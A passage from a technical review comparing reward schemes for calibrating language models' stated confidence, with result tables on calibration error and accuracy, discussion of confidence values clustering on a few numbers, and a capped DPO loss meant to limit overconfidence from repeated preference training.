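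### What accurate confidence costs

Three studies compared the combined reward with a reward for correctness alone, which tends to make models overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that draw on two paragraphs, one or both of which were often missing. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics and tested it on five sets of problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* did much the same, but with eight sets of mathematics problems and eight of general questions.

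| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness alone | Accuracy, combined reward | ECE, correctness alone | ECE, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B, five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B, eight mathematics sets | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
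| Qwen3 8B, eight general sets | 43.9% | 44.0% | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Calibration improved greatly in every comparison, while average accuracy changed by no more than about two points in either direction. Discrimination also improved. On questions like those in training, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.50 when trained with the reward for correctness and 0.69 when trained with the combined reward. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the combined reward, since asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

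The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar questions. An ECE of 0.21 or 0.31 is still poor, and a developer who tested the model only on material like its training data would see a much lower ECE.

Ma and colleagues argue that the combined reward lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 32.0% to 26.7% on one programming test. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the first drop amounts to about two problems. Average accuracy on the five mathematics sets fell by less than a percentage point.

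The paper gives a plausible explanation for a drawback, though. The proof that honest confidence earns the most reward applies to the best possible model, which training may not reach. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If every attempt fails, a wrong solution with 10% confidence earns −0.01, and one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. The first is above the average, so training reinforces all of it, including the faulty reasoning.

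Their remedy is to reward the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. The reward for the reasoning depends only on whether the answer is correct. The target for the confidence statement combines that result with the model's success rate over all its attempts at the problem. This raised average accuracy to 60.8% and lowered ECE slightly, to 0.13. In the third study, however, the method was slightly less accurate on mathematics than the ordinary combined reward (64.7% against 65.3%), and its ECE was only about two points lower.

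Researchers are still changing the training method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence statements from the reasoning as well as from the final answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that depend on several questions at once, and reports that dropping the squared-error term after adding them made little difference or even helped.

### Confidence that clusters on a few values

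A reward can reinforce only the confidence values that a model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before this training, three models gave less than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%. Their stated confidence clustered on a few high values even when their answers were wrong. If a model states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100, it rarely tries 30%, so the training can rarely reinforce that value even when it would earn a higher reward.

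After the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with the combined reward, its confidence still clustered, mostly shifting between a few values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. Ma and colleagues also found clustering after training with the combined reward, in their case at extreme values. Their separate rewards spread confidence more evenly in their own tests but not in the later study.

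The later study addresses this with the preliminary fine-tuning mentioned earlier. The model attempts each question 50 times. The researchers then replace the confidence in each attempt with the midpoint between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get a confidence of 70% and the wrong ones get 20%. The model trains equally often on every confidence value, and it learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers.

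With this preparation, the combined reward reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. AUROC and accuracy rose slightly on both. The content of the practice examples evidently affects the results, since a similar warm-up in *Beyond Binary Rewards* was less successful. It used only 500 examples, with uncertainty analyses written by another model. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

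### Limiting how far a preference can push

Many preferences concern answers that nobody can check, so developers can't pay for accurate confidence in them. They can, however, limit how much each preference changes the model. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling, *M*, on what DPO can gain by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\,\Delta r,\ M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

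Here βΔ*r* measures how far training has widened the gap, *H* is the starting model's uncertainty about the next token, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βΔ*r* reaches *M*, training no longer rewards widening the gap, and the pair stops affecting the model. *M* is 3.8 when the starting model is certain. It falls to about 2.7 when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely ones. Preferences therefore change the model less on questions where it initially had little idea of the answer.

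The researchers tried the ceiling in the earlier stress test, which repeated DPO on the same preference pairs with a Mistral 7B assistant.

| Passes through the pairs | High-confidence errors, ordinary DPO | High-confidence errors, with the ceiling | ECE, ordinary DPO | ECE, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

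After eight passes, the ceiling had prevented 35% of the high-confidence errors, and it had also prevented the loss of accuracy that ordinary DPO caused. After one pass, which is closer to normal practice, it had prevented only 2% of the errors. It made no useful difference to Qwen3 8B, where the gaps had not grown much. Even with the ceiling, the Mistral model's ECE kept rising, and the model still made nearly as many high-confidence errors as before this training. The ceiling is therefore useful mainly against overtraining, and an assistant that is already overconfident needs some other correction.
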